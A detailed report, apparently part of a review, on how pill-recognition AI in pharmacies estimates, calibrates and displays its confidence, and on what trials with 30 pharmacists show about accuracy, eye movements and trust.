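Photographs B and C have the same average but probably need different remedies. In C, every pass gives roughly the same divided answer, as might happen if all the tablets lay with their imprints face down. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from the image itself. More training won't remove it, but another photograph might. In B, the answer changes with the connections that dropout switches off, which suggests that the network hasn't learned a consistent way to treat such an image. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more training photographs of the right kind should reduce it.

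Entropy, a measure of how evenly a set of probabilities is spread, can separate the two:

Total uncertainty = average entropy of the single passes + disagreement between passes

The total is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, and the disagreement is the total minus the first term. With natural logarithms, B and C both have a total of 1.02. In B, 0.71 of this comes from within the passes and 0.31 from disagreement. In C, disagreement contributes less than 0.001. A designer who keeps only the average cannot tell these cases apart. Many medical studies keep both the average and a measure of disagreement. For example, *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection* used dropout with photographs of the retina, and took the mean of the passes as the prediction and their standard deviation as the uncertainty.

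The two kinds of uncertainty are harder to separate in practice than in the formula. In *Explanation and Use of Uncertainty Quantified by Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a study of breast tissue images, high epistemic uncertainty seemed to go with images that had mixed features or possibly the wrong label. By the definitions above, mixed features should count as doubt about the image. The size of the spread also depends on how many connections the developer lets dropout switch off, so 0.32 can mean different things in different models. The Michigan papers call their model a Bayesian neural network because dropout approximates a method that weighs many possible versions of a network by how well they fit the data. *Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning* uses the same technique and finds it practical, but acknowledges a dispute over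 whether its spread should be called Bayesian uncertainty.

### Checking the numbers against results

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right. Among all photographs to which it gives a confidence of 0.80, it should name the right product for 80%. Evaluators usually check this by sorting test photographs into bins by confidence and comparing each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the gaps:

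ECE = sum over all bins of (photographs in the bin ÷ all photographs) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The next table works this out for 1,000 invented photographs.

| Confidence | Photographs | Average confidence | Right answers | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 30 | 0.70 | 18 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.003 |
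| 0.8 to 0.9 | 50 | 0.86 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.003 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 900 | 0.99 | 882 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.009 |
| All | 1,000 | 0.965 | 948 | 0.948 | | **0.017** |

The overall ECE is only 0.017, but the two lowest bins each have a gap of ten percentage points. They barely affect the ECE because so few photographs fall into them, yet they are where a pharmacist most needs a reliable figure. The table also shows that a well-calibrated model can make confident mistakes, since 18 of the 52 errors have a confidence above 0.9.

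Lester, Li and colleagues published a calibration check for their earlier model, a ResNet-18 without the 50 passes. On 65,274 test photographs of 345 products, it was right 99.13% of the time with an average confidence of 98.39%, so it was slightly underconfident and its ECE was at least 0.007. The gap between confidence and accuracy was wider in the lower bins. The model was right for 89% of the 471 photographs where it gave a probability between 0.7 and 0.8, and for 36% of the 36 photographs between 0.2 and 0.3. Only 2.2% of photographs had a confidence below 0.8. *Confidence-based classification of clinically significant prostate cancer on biparametric MRI*, which used dropout on a harder task, reported confidence below 0.8 for 19.2% of images.

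No calibration figure has been found for the dropout model that the pharmacists used, and the earlier result can't substitute for one. Chen and colleagues note that large networks are usually overconfident, whereas averaging over dropout passes tends to lower confidence, and accuracy alone doesn't show which effect is stronger. Pill recognition researchers generally pay little attention to calibration. *Artificial intelligence for medication recognition and safety*, a 2026 systematic review, tabulates accuracy, precision, recall and similar scores for five classification studies, but includes no measure of calibration.

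Lester, Li and colleagues suggest that an underconfident model could lead pharmacists to rely on it too much, because they would find it right more often than its stated probabilities imply, and that an overconfident one could discourage them from using it. That may happen over months of use, but in a single check the opposite seems more likely, because a pharmacist who sees 99% beside a wrong answer has less reason to look again.

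### Why 90% can mean different things for "accept" and "reject"

Even when a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated for identifying products, that calibration doesn't carry over to its advice. Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.90 for each of 1,000 vials and identifies 900 of them correctly. Ten of the vials are misfills, and the model is equally accurate on these and on the correct fills.

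The model identifies the right product for 891 of the 990 correct fills and advises "accept". It advises "reject" for the other 99, which it misidentifies, and for at least nine of the ten misfills. So "accept" is right at least 99.8% of the time, while "reject" is right for at most ten vials in 109, or 9%. The software would show 90% beside both. That figure differs from the actual rates because the model uses only the photograph, not the fact that most vials hold what the prescription says. Developers should therefore check calibration separately for "accept" and "reject", on vials with a realistic share of misfills.

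The experiments also distorted calibration because the researchers selected extra errors, which raised the error rate from 1.54% to 21% and multiplied the odds of an error by 17. If they drew these errors evenly from all levels of confidence, a photograph with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.90 would have been right only about 35% of the time in the experiment. Kim, Rowell and colleagues (2026) stress that they did not alter the model's outputs, but selecting which outputs to include can still change calibration. Pharmacists in these studies may have learned to give the confidence display less weight than it would deserve at work.

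### Correcting the probabilities

Temperature scaling is a simple way to correct a model that is generally overconfident or underconfident. The developer divides every score by a number T before applying softmax, and chooses the T that best fits labelled photographs the network did not train on. If three products have scores of 4, 2 and 1, softmax alone gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. With T = 2, the scores become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the probabilities become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. A T below 1 would raise the highest probability instead, as the underconfident ResNet-18 would need.

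With a single pass, scaling doesn't change the order of the products, so accuracy stays the same. With 50 passes, scaling each one before averaging can occasionally change which product comes first, so the developer has to measure accuracy again. One value of T also can't correct a model that is overconfident about white tablets and underconfident about triangular ones.

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible products that contains the right one at a chosen rate, such as 99%. It works as follows:

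1. Take labelled photographs that played no part in training, for example 999 of them.
2. For each one, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct product. A high result means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the results from lowest to highest and take the one in position 0.99 × (999 + 1), which is the 990th. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new photograph, include every product whose probability is at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

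With this cut-off, the set for photograph A contains only trazodone, while the sets for B and C contain all three drugs. If the prescription is for glipizide, the set for A supports rejecting the vial, and the other two are inconclusive. A designer can base an "unsure" answer on these sets, but choosing the error rate is still a judgement about safety and workload.

The guarantee doesn't depend on the model being well calibrated, but it requires new photographs to come from the same mix as the labelled ones. It holds only on average across all photographs, so sets that include the right product 99% of the time overall could still miss it every time for one rare drug. A pharmacy that wants the guarantee for each high-risk drug needs enough labelled photographs of each one to calculate a separate cut-off, and three are too few.

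### Look-alike pills and poor photographs

Of the errors included in Kim, Rowell and colleagues' experiment on timing, 93% were between pills of the same colour and shape, 5% between pills that differed only in shape, and 2% between pills that differed only in colour. For the earlier ResNet-18, 67% of 536 errors were between pills of the same colour and shape. Part of this difference may arise because the later experiment left out blurred photographs, which can produce stranger mistakes.

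Different strengths of the same drug are particularly hard to tell apart. Lester, Li and colleagues give the example of paroxetine, an antidepressant. One manufacturer's 30 mg and 40 mg tablets are both round and blue with an M on one side. They differ only in the imprint on the other side, N3 or N4, and in size, which is hard to judge from a photograph. Nearly a fifth of the errors were between products that shared a manufacturer, colour, shape and at least one character of the imprint.

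Some confusions are more dangerous than others. The ResNet-18 classified amiodarone, a heart-rhythm drug, as allopurinol in 21 of 31 photographs. Chen and colleagues' ResNet-34, which had only 20 products to choose from, made the same mistake once in 39. To reduce such errors, Chen and colleagues slightly altered training photographs to make dangerous wrong answers more likely, then trained the network to classify the altered photographs correctly. A pharmacist had assigned penalties of 8 or 10 to the most dangerous confusions and 1 to the rest. The total penalty on the test set fell from 36 to 18, with accuracy almost unchanged at 99.68%. A simpler method leaves the network unchanged and multiplies its probabilities by the penalties before choosing an answer, but this works only if the probabilities are reliable.

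The background and framing of the photograph also matter. Lester, Li and colleagues found an unusual background in 44 of the 536 wrongly identified photographs, compared with 2 of 536 correctly identified ones. They had excluded 35 other errors because the photographs did not show the inside of a vial from above. Sixteen of these showed only plastic bottles, yet the model predicted a drug for each. All the photographs came from one machine, so a pharmacy with a different camera or lighting should expect lower accuracy and can't assume the calibration still holds.

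A vial that contains two drugs is another problem, because the model gives one product code for the whole photograph. Pharmacists in Zheng and colleagues' focus groups raised this concern. The prototype could give a low confidence when something looked unexpected and mark the suspicious area on the image, which they thought would help but not solve the problem. A few wrong tablets at the bottom of the vial would not affect the confidence.

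### Products the model has never seen

Softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the products the model knows. It has no option for "none of these", so a tablet from outside the 352 products still receives one of their names, possibly with high confidence. Many tablets are outside that list: *ePillID Dataset* (Usuyama, Larios Delgado and colleagues, 2020) describes a test collection of 4,902 pill types, about 14 times as many as the model knows.

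Changes of supplier make this a routine problem. Zheng and colleagues' pharmacists described having to buy from unfamiliar manufacturers during shortages, sometimes abroad, whose codes might be missing from the software's database. The new tablets may look quite different. In Chen and colleagues' set, one company's ranitidine 150 mg is brown and another's is orange. If the prescribed product isn't on the model's list, the model can never predict it and will advise "reject" even when the vial is filled correctly. Software can prevent this by checking the list for the prescribed code and giving no advice if it is absent. That check doesn't help when the prescribed product is on the list but the vial contains a look-alike that isn't. The model may then name the prescribed product, causing a false approval.

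Neither temperature scaling nor a wide dropout spread reliably catches such cases. *CDD-RFLNet*, a recent paper on detecting faked videos, notes that softmax confidence can remain high for unfamiliar inputs, and that temperature scaling improves calibration for known classes without guaranteeing that a model will recognise when an input belongs to none of them. It describes two other signals, energy-based scoring and Mahalanobis distance. Energy-based scoring uses the overall size of the network's raw scores, which softmax discards. Scores of 4, 2 and 1 give the same probabilities as 14, 12 and 11, but a photograph that produces only low scores may be unlike anything in the training set. Mahalanobis distance measures how far the network's internal description of an image lies from those of the known classes. Both signals need a cut-off, and one that works for one set of test images may fail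 on another.

Research on pill recognition has concentrated on teaching models new products quickly. In *A dataset of medication images with instance segmentation masks* (2026), models learned to classify new pill types accurately from as little as one labelled example each, but did much worse where pills overlapped, as they normally do in a vial. In *Evaluating Few-Shot Pill Recognition Under Visual Domain Shift* (2026), models still classified pills reliably when the setting changed, but heavy overlap again caused problems, with many pills missed and others poorly located. *CNN-Based Automatic Tablet Classification Using a Vibration-Controlled Bowl Feeder*, a 2025 study with 102 pill types, reported more failures in real-world conditions than in testing, and warned that damaged imprints and turned-over pills could reduce accuracy.

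These results suggest that a pharmacy could add a new manufacturer's tablet to the model with a modest number of photographs, once somebody knows that the tablet is new. Detecting a new tablet without being told is a separate ability. Developers can test it by leaving, say, 50 of the 352 products out of training, showing the model photographs of them, and counting how many receive a confidence as high as that of familiar products. The omitted products should include some that look like the remaining ones, since an unknown purple triangle is much easier to detect than another round white tablet.

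## Choosing how to show confidence

A model's confidence can appear on the pharmacist's screen as a percentage, a word, a colour, a chart or a short list of products. The Michigan group chose a chart after asking pharmacists what they wanted, then tested it in an experiment with 30 pharmacists. Most of the evidence on other formats comes from studies of other tasks, such as planning nurses' shifts or answering medical questions.

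### What pharmacists asked for

Zheng and colleagues ran three rounds of online focus groups between September 2021 and July 2022. Eight pharmacists attended the first two rounds and seven the third. In the first round, each pharmacist received a slide with a reference image, a photograph of a fill and the prescription details, and added the help they would want from the software. One put a green tick or a red cross beside each item the software had checked. Another drew a percentage, like the match score in facial recognition, but preferred the ticks after hearing about them.

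The pharmacists said they worked through a mental checklist of NDC, imprint, colour, shape, size, quantity and label. They wanted the software to check the same items and show that it had. If it rejected a vial, they wanted it to name the drug inside. They didn't want a machine voice or a stream of pop-ups.

The second round focused on a prototype that showed a probability for each NDC and marked suspicious areas of the photograph with a heat map. The pharmacists asked to see the second most likely product, enlarged imprints and views from other angles. Some suggested photographing the pills on a tray instead of in the bottle. For the third round, the researchers supplied ready-made screen elements, and teams of two or three had 8 to 10 minutes to arrange them.

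The pharmacists disagreed about whether to show confidence as a number. Some feared that colleagues would interpret the same figure differently, so that a vial might pass in one pharmacy and fail in another. Others wanted to know the predicted accuracy, particularly because nobody had set a threshold for automatic approval. They proposed combining numbers with a graph and adding a tutorial or definitions to explain both.

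The final prototype had four parts: the match plot, the confidence histogram, a picture of the second most likely product, and a label reading match, unmatched or unsure. It no longer included the heat map. Later experiments used only the match plot and the histogram, so they did not test the picture of the second most likely product, although pharmacists had specifically asked for that information. Zheng and colleagues also caution that what people think of a design in focus groups may differ from what they do with it.

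### Drawing the match plot and the histogram

The match plot is a row of four boxes, one each for imprint, colour, shape and score line. A box has a green tick if the predicted and prescribed products share that feature, and a red cross if they don't. Four ticks mean "accept", and any cross means "reject". Size was on the pharmacists' checklist but has no box, even though it is one of only two visible differences between the paroxetine 30 mg and 40 mg tablets described earlier.

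The histogram is a bar chart of the 50 probabilities that the model gives to its predicted product. The horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, and each bar's height shows how many of the 50 probabilities fall in its range. Bars for high probabilities are green, and those for lower ones are yellow or red. The table gives two invented cases for a paroxetine 30 mg prescription, with the chart simplified to five bars.

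| | Confident case | Doubtful case |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted product | Paroxetine 30 mg | Paroxetine 30 mg |
| Match plot | Four green ticks | Four green ticks |
| Predictions from 0.8 to 1.0 (green) | 50 | 6 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 (yellow) | 0 | 13 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 (yellow) | 0 | 15 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 (red) | 0 | 11 |
| 0 to 0.2 (red) | 0 | 5 |
| Average | 0.97 | 0.52 |

The histogram shows a single tall green bar at the right-hand end in the confident case, and a low hill of bars in three colours across the whole chart in the doubtful case. The match plot is the same in both cases because it depends only on which product came first, so the histogram is the only sign of doubt on the screen.

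The histogram can mislead pharmacists. In the prototype, a peak meant high certainty and a flat chart meant low certainty. But when the model gives roughly the same divided answer on every pass, as it did for photograph C in the previous section, the chart has a narrow peak at about 0.50. A pharmacist who has learned that peaks mean certainty would mistake this for a confident answer. Training should therefore teach people to check where the bars are before they consider how widely the bars spread.

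The other problem is that green has two meanings. In the match plot it supports accepting the vial, but in the histogram it only means that the model has identified the product with high confidence. If the vial contains the 40 mg tablets and the model identifies them with high confidence, the screen shows a red cross for the imprint beside a tall green bar. A title such as "How sure the software is that this is paroxetine 40 mg" would make the histogram clearer.

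Two of the four boxes in the match plot, colour and shape, are also of little use when the AI is most likely to be wrong, because it mostly confuses products that share a colour and shape. Suppose a vial correctly contains paroxetine 30 mg, but the AI identifies the tablets as 40 mg. The plot shows a cross beside the imprint and ticks beside colour and shape, exactly as it would if the vial really did contain 40 mg tablets. A wrong approval shows four ticks, as a correct one does. In all these cases the pharmacist has to read the imprint herself. The colour and shape boxes are more informative for a misfill such as a brown tablet in place of an orange one, but she would probably notice that anyway.

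For their 2026 experiment on timing, Kim and colleagues added text to the match plot. The software now gives the predicted product's feature, such as its imprint, beside a red cross. A pharmacist checking the paroxetine tablets could look for N4. The experiment did not compare this version with the older one.

### Where pharmacists looked

Tsai and colleagues used webcams to track the eye movements of the 30 pharmacists in the Michigan trial. Fifteen saw the match plot alone, and fifteen saw it with the histogram. All of them also checked 100 vials without AI. When AI advice was on the screen, 19% to 26% of fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one spot) were on the areas that displayed it.

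| | No AI | Match plot alone | Match plot and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Looked first at** | | | |
| Reference image | 74.4% | 45.6% | 33.7% |
| Photograph of the fill | 25.6% | 12.7% | 19.4% |
| Match plot | – | 41.7% | 41.8% |
| Histogram | – | – | 5.1% |
| **Looked last at** | | | |
| Reference image | 33.6% | 20.2% | 10.5% |
| Photograph of the fill | 66.4% | 47.7% | 24.4% |
| Match plot | – | 32.1% | 14.5% |
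| Histogram | – | – | 50.6% |
| **Median time spent on** | | | |
| Photograph of the fill | 0.80 s | 0.80 s | 0.92 s |
| Match plot | – | 0.33 s | 0.27 s |
| Histogram | – | – | 0.27 s |

With either display, pharmacists looked at the match plot first in about 42% of checks, so they often saw the AI's opinion before the pills. They still looked at the photograph of the fill about as often with the match plot alone (an average of 4.3 fixations) as without AI (4.4), and more often with both displays (5.1). The AI areas took a larger share of attention mainly because pharmacists looked around more in total.

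Tsai and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra 0.12 seconds that pharmacists spent on the fill when they had the histogram. The histogram may have made them doubt the advice and look at the pills again, which would be useful because the group with only the match plot may have been relying too much on the AI. Or it may have confused them and added to their mental load. They lean towards the second explanation and favour the simpler match plot, citing earlier research on factory software in which complicated screens increased mental load, though less for experts than for novices.

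The data give some support to rechecking as the explanation for the extra time. Tsai and colleagues report that the extra time arose mainly when the AI's advice was wrong. A chart that was hard to read should slow people down on every vial. They treat longer fixations as a sign of greater mental load, but the median fixation lasted about 0.22 seconds in every area, whichever display was present. Lester and colleagues analysed decisions from the same trial and found that pharmacists with the histogram usually decided faster, which is also hard to reconcile with overload.

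However, the order in which people looked at the screen suggests that the histogram did not regularly prompt them to look at the pills again. In checks with the histogram, they looked last at the photograph of the fill only a quarter of the time, and last at the histogram half the time. The layout may partly explain this, because the AI help was at the bottom right of the screen, where people who read from left to right tend to finish.

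The difference of 0.12 seconds is uncertain because it comes from comparing two separate groups of 15 pharmacists. The histogram group's average age was 36, and the other group's was 43. The statistical test also treated about 1,400 checks in each group as independent, although each pharmacist contributed up to 100 of them, so a few slow readers could have produced much of the difference. The trial excluded anyone who needed bifocals or other glasses with more than one power, so it probably missed many older pharmacists.

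An evaluator could distinguish between the two explanations for the extra time by comparing how long each pharmacist spends on vials with solid green histograms and on equally difficult vials with mixed colours. Extra time only on the mixed vials would suggest rechecking, while extra time on both would suggest that the chart is a burden.

The difference between wrong and right advice was larger. Pharmacists spent a median of 1.30 seconds looking at the photograph of the fill when the advice was wrong and 0.81 seconds when it was right. Tsai and colleagues attribute the extra time to the advice, but the model mostly confuses products that look alike, which would probably take longer to check even without AI. The unaided checks used different products, so they can't show which explanation is correct.

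### What the histogram did to trust

Each time, before the pharmacists rated their trust, the software told them whether their decision was correct and whether the vial had been filled correctly. From these ratings, Kim and colleagues concluded in the 2025 trust study that the histogram significantly increased trust at the end of the experiment.

That conclusion depends on the choice of test. The result was t(28) = −1.854, with a p-value of .04 in the published paper and, more exactly, .037 in *Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition Technology* (Kim, Marshall and colleagues, 2024), the version the group submitted to the journal. The published paper describes the test as one-tailed, meaning it looked only for an increase in trust. A two-tailed test, which also allows for a decrease, would give about .07, above the usual threshold of .05.

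The two-tailed figure is more useful here because a designer would equally want to know if the histogram reduced trust, although the one-tailed test was legitimate because Kim and colleagues had predicted the direction. End trust was also only the last of each pharmacist's 100 ratings. Averaged over all the ratings, trust was 76.9 out of 100 with the histogram and 70.3 without it, but the difference was not significant even on the one-tailed test (p = .16). The histogram may raise trust, but the evidence from these 30 people is weak.

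The changes from one rating to the next are more informative. In the table, Cohen's d is the size of the difference between the two displays, measured in standard deviations.

| AI advice | Trust without the histogram | Trust with the histogram | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct fill (right) | Rose | Rose more | 0.21 |
| Accepted a misfill (false approval) | Fell | Fell much more | 0.71 |
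| Rejected a misfill (right) | Rose | Fell | 0.31 |
| Rejected a correct fill (false rejection) | Fell | Fell about as much | 0.05 |

With the histogram, pharmacists' trust in the AI fell significantly more after a false approval than after a false rejection, which fits the greater harm a false approval can do. Without the histogram, the difference was not significant. Kim and colleagues suggest that pharmacists reacted strongly to false approvals because the histogram had made the AI seem certain of its wrong answer. However, each pharmacist saw only two false approvals, so this result is based on 30 ratings per display.

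When the AI advised "accept", pharmacists could not tell from the histogram which approvals were wrong. The chart was solid green for all 60 correct fills that the AI approved, and it also showed high certainty for the false approvals. A confidence display can flag an error only if the model's confidence was low when it made the error.

Trust fell in the histogram group when the AI correctly rejected a misfill, even though feedback had just confirmed that the vial was wrong. For 16 of the 22 correctly rejected vials, the histogram's bars were spread out and mixed in colour. One pharmacist said they trusted the AI even less when the boxes were not all green and the histogram had several colours. If pharmacists at work also discount rejections that look uncertain, they could miss misfills that the software has found.

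Part of the problem may be that the software reports the probability of the predicted product even when it advises "reject", as in the earlier glipizide example. If the model splits nearly all the probability between two products, neither of which was prescribed, the histogram makes a well-founded warning look doubtful. For "reject" advice, developers should instead show the probability that the product is not the one prescribed.

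Trust in the histogram group also depended less on previous ratings. Kim and colleagues see this as an advantage, because pharmacists seemed to respond more to the vial in front of them. It could equally mean that the colourful chart made their ratings less stable.

The pharmacists' comments were mixed. One slowed down as soon as red and yellow appeared, and thought knowing about the uncertainty could itself help. Another thought the chart would be too much for people uncomfortable with statistics or technology. A third was sceptical at first because the chart was unfamiliar, but said trust grew quickly with more examples.

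### Percentages, ranges and words

Before 2025, experiments with users other than pharmacists gave some reason to expect that showing uncertainty would help. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) summarise two of them in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*. In a skin cancer screening task, people adjusted their reliance on the AI more appropriately when it expressed uncertainty as a frequency, such as "7 cases in 10". In the other study, 17 members of the public estimating house prices reasoned more carefully and relied on the model less when they could see its uncertainty.

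Rollwagen and colleagues' own study was less encouraging. They built a scheduling tool that forecasts a hospital ward's nursing needs and staff absences, and tested it with nurses and shift planners. The forecasts came with 95% prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. Participants often misinterpreted these intervals and became less confident in their decisions after seeing them. Professional experience evidently doesn't guarantee that someone can read a statistical display. Shift planners also work weeks ahead and have time to study a chart, while a pharmacist looks at the histogram for about a quarter of a second.

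A single percentage is quicker to read than a range but, as the previous section showed, a bare "90%" can be far from the chance that "reject" advice is right. A frequency can show how often the advice was right, as in "Of the last 100 warnings like this, 9 were misfills." To produce that figure, the pharmacy would need a record of past warnings and what was in the vials. An accurate figure of 9 in 100 might also lead pharmacists to ignore warnings, even though a flagged vial would still be far more likely than average to be a misfill.

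Words such as "low confidence" are quicker still. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a chatbot began its answers with expressions of doubt. People relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot wrote "I'm not sure, but...", and the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." worked less well. The paper also cites research in which ordered levels of uncertainty helped people decide when to use a model. If the same holds for checking pills, a few labelled bands might work as well as an exact figure. Bands would also address the focus groups' concern about individual interpretation, because the pharmacy would set the cut-offs for everyone. The cut-offs should reflect how often the advice is right, and "accept" and "reject" need separate ones.

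Colour can reinforce any of these formats, but it shouldn't be the only signal, since some people cannot easily tell red from green. The match plot avoids this problem by using ticks and crosses. A confidence label could be blue or grey, which would reserve red for mismatches and green for matches.

### More detail can mean less checking

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether people use AI more carefully when they can see which part of an answer is uncertain. They gave 192 participants eight difficult medical questions, each with an answer from a language model. Four of the eight answers were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step in the reasoning, or red shading behind uncertain words.

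The shading made participants agree with the AI more often. The other two formats did not, but they made participants less confident in their own answers. Participants who saw a score for each step also did fewer internet searches and followed fewer links to check the facts. None of the formats reliably improved accuracy. Because each format used a different method to calculate uncertainty, appearance alone may not explain these effects.

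Where someone else might search the internet, a pharmacist can look at the pills again. This takes about a second, so she has less reason to skip it than someone facing an obscure medical question. Still, the study gives reason for caution about any detailed display that pharmacists might rely on instead of looking. The closest equivalent to shaded words is a heat map on the photograph. Pharmacists in the focus groups found one helpful, but Zheng and colleagues note that such maps can be unreliable and confusing.

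An older experiment on leaf classification, described by Kim and colleagues in the trust study, suggests that too little detail can also make explanations hard to use. Participants saw explanations either as example images or as charts of the leaf's features. The designers had left detailed descriptions out of the charts to avoid overloading people, but participants struggled to interpret the charts, and experts wanted more information. The original match plot has a similar weakness, because a red cross beside "imprint" doesn't show which imprint the software expected.

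### Finding the doubtful feature

Developers can find which feature is in doubt by adding up the probabilities of all products that share it. In the doubtful paroxetine case, suppose the averages are 0.52 for the 30 mg tablet, 0.46 for the 40 mg tablet and 0.02 for another round blue tablet with a different imprint.

1. All three products are blue, so the probability that the tablets are blue is 0.52 + 0.46 + 0.02 = 1.00.
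2. All three are round, so the probability for that shape is also 1.00.
3. Only the 30 mg tablet has the imprint N3, so the probability of N3 is 0.52.

The current match plot would give all three features a green tick. A plot based on these sums would mark only the imprint as doubtful. The screen could then show the imprint from the photograph, enlarged, beside the reference, which would also meet the pharmacists' request for a closer view.

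Like the model's other probabilities, these sums can be high but wrong for a tablet that was not in its training data. The method only identifies the feature that separates the products the model rates as likely, and doesn't test whether the software can read an imprint in the photograph.

A prediction set gives the pharmacist similar help by naming the candidates, such as "paroxetine 30 mg or 40 mg". The Michigan experiments did not test prediction sets. The closest feature in the prototype was a picture of the second most likely product, which shows the pharmacist what to rule out but not how likely that product is. A set of two products is easy to use, but a set of seven round white tablets gives the pharmacist a longer list to read and barely narrows down what to check.

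### Formats for a check that lasts seconds

Pharmacists spent a median of 0.27 to 0.33 seconds on each AI display, barely longer than a single fixation. The table shows how different formats might present the doubtful paroxetine case to someone who will glance at it only once or twice. The frequency in the table is invented.

| Format | What the pharmacist would see | In its favour | Against it |
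|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "52%: paroxetine 30 mg" | Short and exact | Pharmacists may apply different personal cut-offs |
| Frequency | "Advice like this was right for 60 vials in 100" | Refers to the advice itself | Takes longer to read and needs local records |
| Verbal band | "Low confidence" | Readable at a glance, with the same cut-offs for everyone | Gives no hint of what to check |
| Colour | A blue border around the advice | Noticeable without a direct look | Needs a word or symbol to explain it |
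| Histogram | A low hill in red, yellow and green | Separates steady doubt from disagreement between predictions | Needs training, and can make a sound rejection look weak |
| Prediction set | "Paroxetine 30 mg or 40 mg" | Names the look-alike | Becomes a burden when the list is long |
| Doubtful feature | "Check imprint: N3 or N4?" | Directs the eye to the difference that matters | May draw attention away from other faults |

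For routine checks, the strongest case is for showing a verbal confidence band with the doubtful feature. This takes only a few words and prompts the pharmacist to recheck the pills rather than interpret a statistic. When the model's confidence is high, the band alone is enough. The histogram may be more useful in training, or on a second screen for pharmacists who want to know why confidence is low.

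No experiment has compared the combination with the histogram or the plain match plot, so this preference rests on how briefly pharmacists look at the display and on the kind of mistakes the model makes. A fair comparison would use the same vials for every format and include false approvals made with both high and low confidence. When a false approval has high confidence, every format in the table would look reassuring, and the pharmacist would still have to read the imprint unprompted.

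## Checking whether showing confidence changed pharmacists' decisions

The Michigan group's 2023 trial tested whether pharmacists decide better when they can see the AI's confidence. Lester and colleagues conclude that the histogram made pharmacists faster and protected them from false approvals, but their figures support only part of this. Pharmacists who saw the histogram caught more misfills than those who saw only the match plot, but they also rejected more correctly filled vials. The claim about false approvals is based on a difference of two decisions out of 30.

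### One experiment, three papers

The researchers recruited pharmacists through two professional networks, one in Minnesota and one in Michigan. They screened 40 people, excluded nine and randomly assigned the other 31 to one of two displays. One participant had technical problems, which left 15 pharmacists with the match plot alone and 15 with the match plot and histogram. Each checked a block of 100 vials with AI advice and another of 100 without, with the order of the blocks randomized. A video explained the task and the assigned display. The session took about an hour, and the software recorded each decision and how long it took.

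Each AI block contained 24 misfills. The AI's advice was wrong for 18 vials; the 21% that Lester and colleagues report as incorrect advice counts misidentified products. Kim and colleagues explain in the trust study that pharmacists got feedback after each decision, so they could learn how often the AI failed much faster than they would at work.

The accuracy, eye-tracking and trust papers all describe this one experiment with the same 30 pharmacists, so they can't independently confirm one another. Syfrah (2025), a website that republishes trial registrations, lists decision accuracy, cognitive effort and trust as the three primary outcomes of a single study. The papers' recommendations also differ, with Lester and colleagues favouring the histogram and Tsai and colleagues favouring the simpler match plot.

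The team registered the trial in January 2025, about 20 months after the last pharmacist took part, so the registration did not commit them in advance to particular comparisons. The accuracy paper alone allows 24 pairwise comparisons, because it covers three conditions, four combinations of fill and advice, and two outcomes (accuracy and time).

### Accuracy in each of the four cases

The table gives the share of correct decisions. The counts in brackets come from multiplying the published percentages by the number of decisions. Vials checked without AI can't be grouped by the AI's advice, so each unaided figure appears twice.

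| Fill and AI advice | Decisions per display | No AI | Match plot alone | Match plot and histogram |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misfill, AI advises "reject" | 330 | 81.2% | 91.8% (303) | 96.1% (317) |
| Misfill, AI advises "accept" (false approval) | 30 | 81.2% | 76.7% (23) | 83.3% (25) |
| Correct fill, AI advises "accept" | 900 | 94.6% | 99.2% (893) | 94.1% (847) |
| Correct fill, AI advises "reject" (false rejection) | 240 | 94.6% | 81.2% (195) | 86.2% (207) |
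| **All vials** | 1,500 | **91.3%** | **94.2%** | **93.1%** |

The bracketed counts reproduce the published overall figures to within 0.1 percentage points, so they should be close to the real ones.

Pharmacists were most accurate overall with the match plot alone, but they made only 18 more correct decisions in 1,500 than with the histogram. That difference could easily be chance (p ≈ .18 in a simple test). Lester and colleagues report a significant difference in overall accuracy (p = .001), but their test compares all three conditions at once, and the result probably reflects mainly the gap between having AI advice and having none.

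The AI's advice was right for 82% of the vials. Pharmacists working alone were more accurate than the AI, and they were more accurate still with its help, even though the researchers had deliberately increased its error rate.

Wrong advice had its clearest effect when the AI rejected a correct fill. Pharmacists would have wrongly rejected about 13 of the 240 good vials at their unaided rate, but they rejected 33 with the histogram and 45 with the match plot alone. Some of this excess may come from the photographs, because images the model misread may also have been harder for people to judge.

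### The evidence on false approvals

False approvals are the errors that matter most for patients, but each pharmacist saw only two in the trial. Kim and colleagues explain that the researchers wanted the AI to seem useful while still making enough mistakes to study. The published comparison of 83.3% with 76.7% is therefore between 25 and 23 misfills caught out of 30.

Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives a p-value of about .75. A rough 95% confidence interval for the effect of the histogram runs from 14 percentage points worse to 27 points better. This interval is too narrow, because all 15 pharmacists in each group saw the same two vials, and another pair of look-alikes might have produced quite a different result.

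Pharmacists without AI rejected 81.2% of misfills, equivalent to about 24 out of 30. That rate falls between the results for the two displays, so the trial doesn't clearly show that false approvals made either group miss misfills they would otherwise have caught. It doesn't show that false approvals are harmless either, because a large effect could go undetected in only 30 decisions.

The histograms for the two false approvals also showed high certainty, so they can't have helped pharmacists with these vials by warning them that the AI was unsure. Seeing histograms might have made pharmacists more wary of the AI in general, but then they should also have been more wary on vials where its advice was right.

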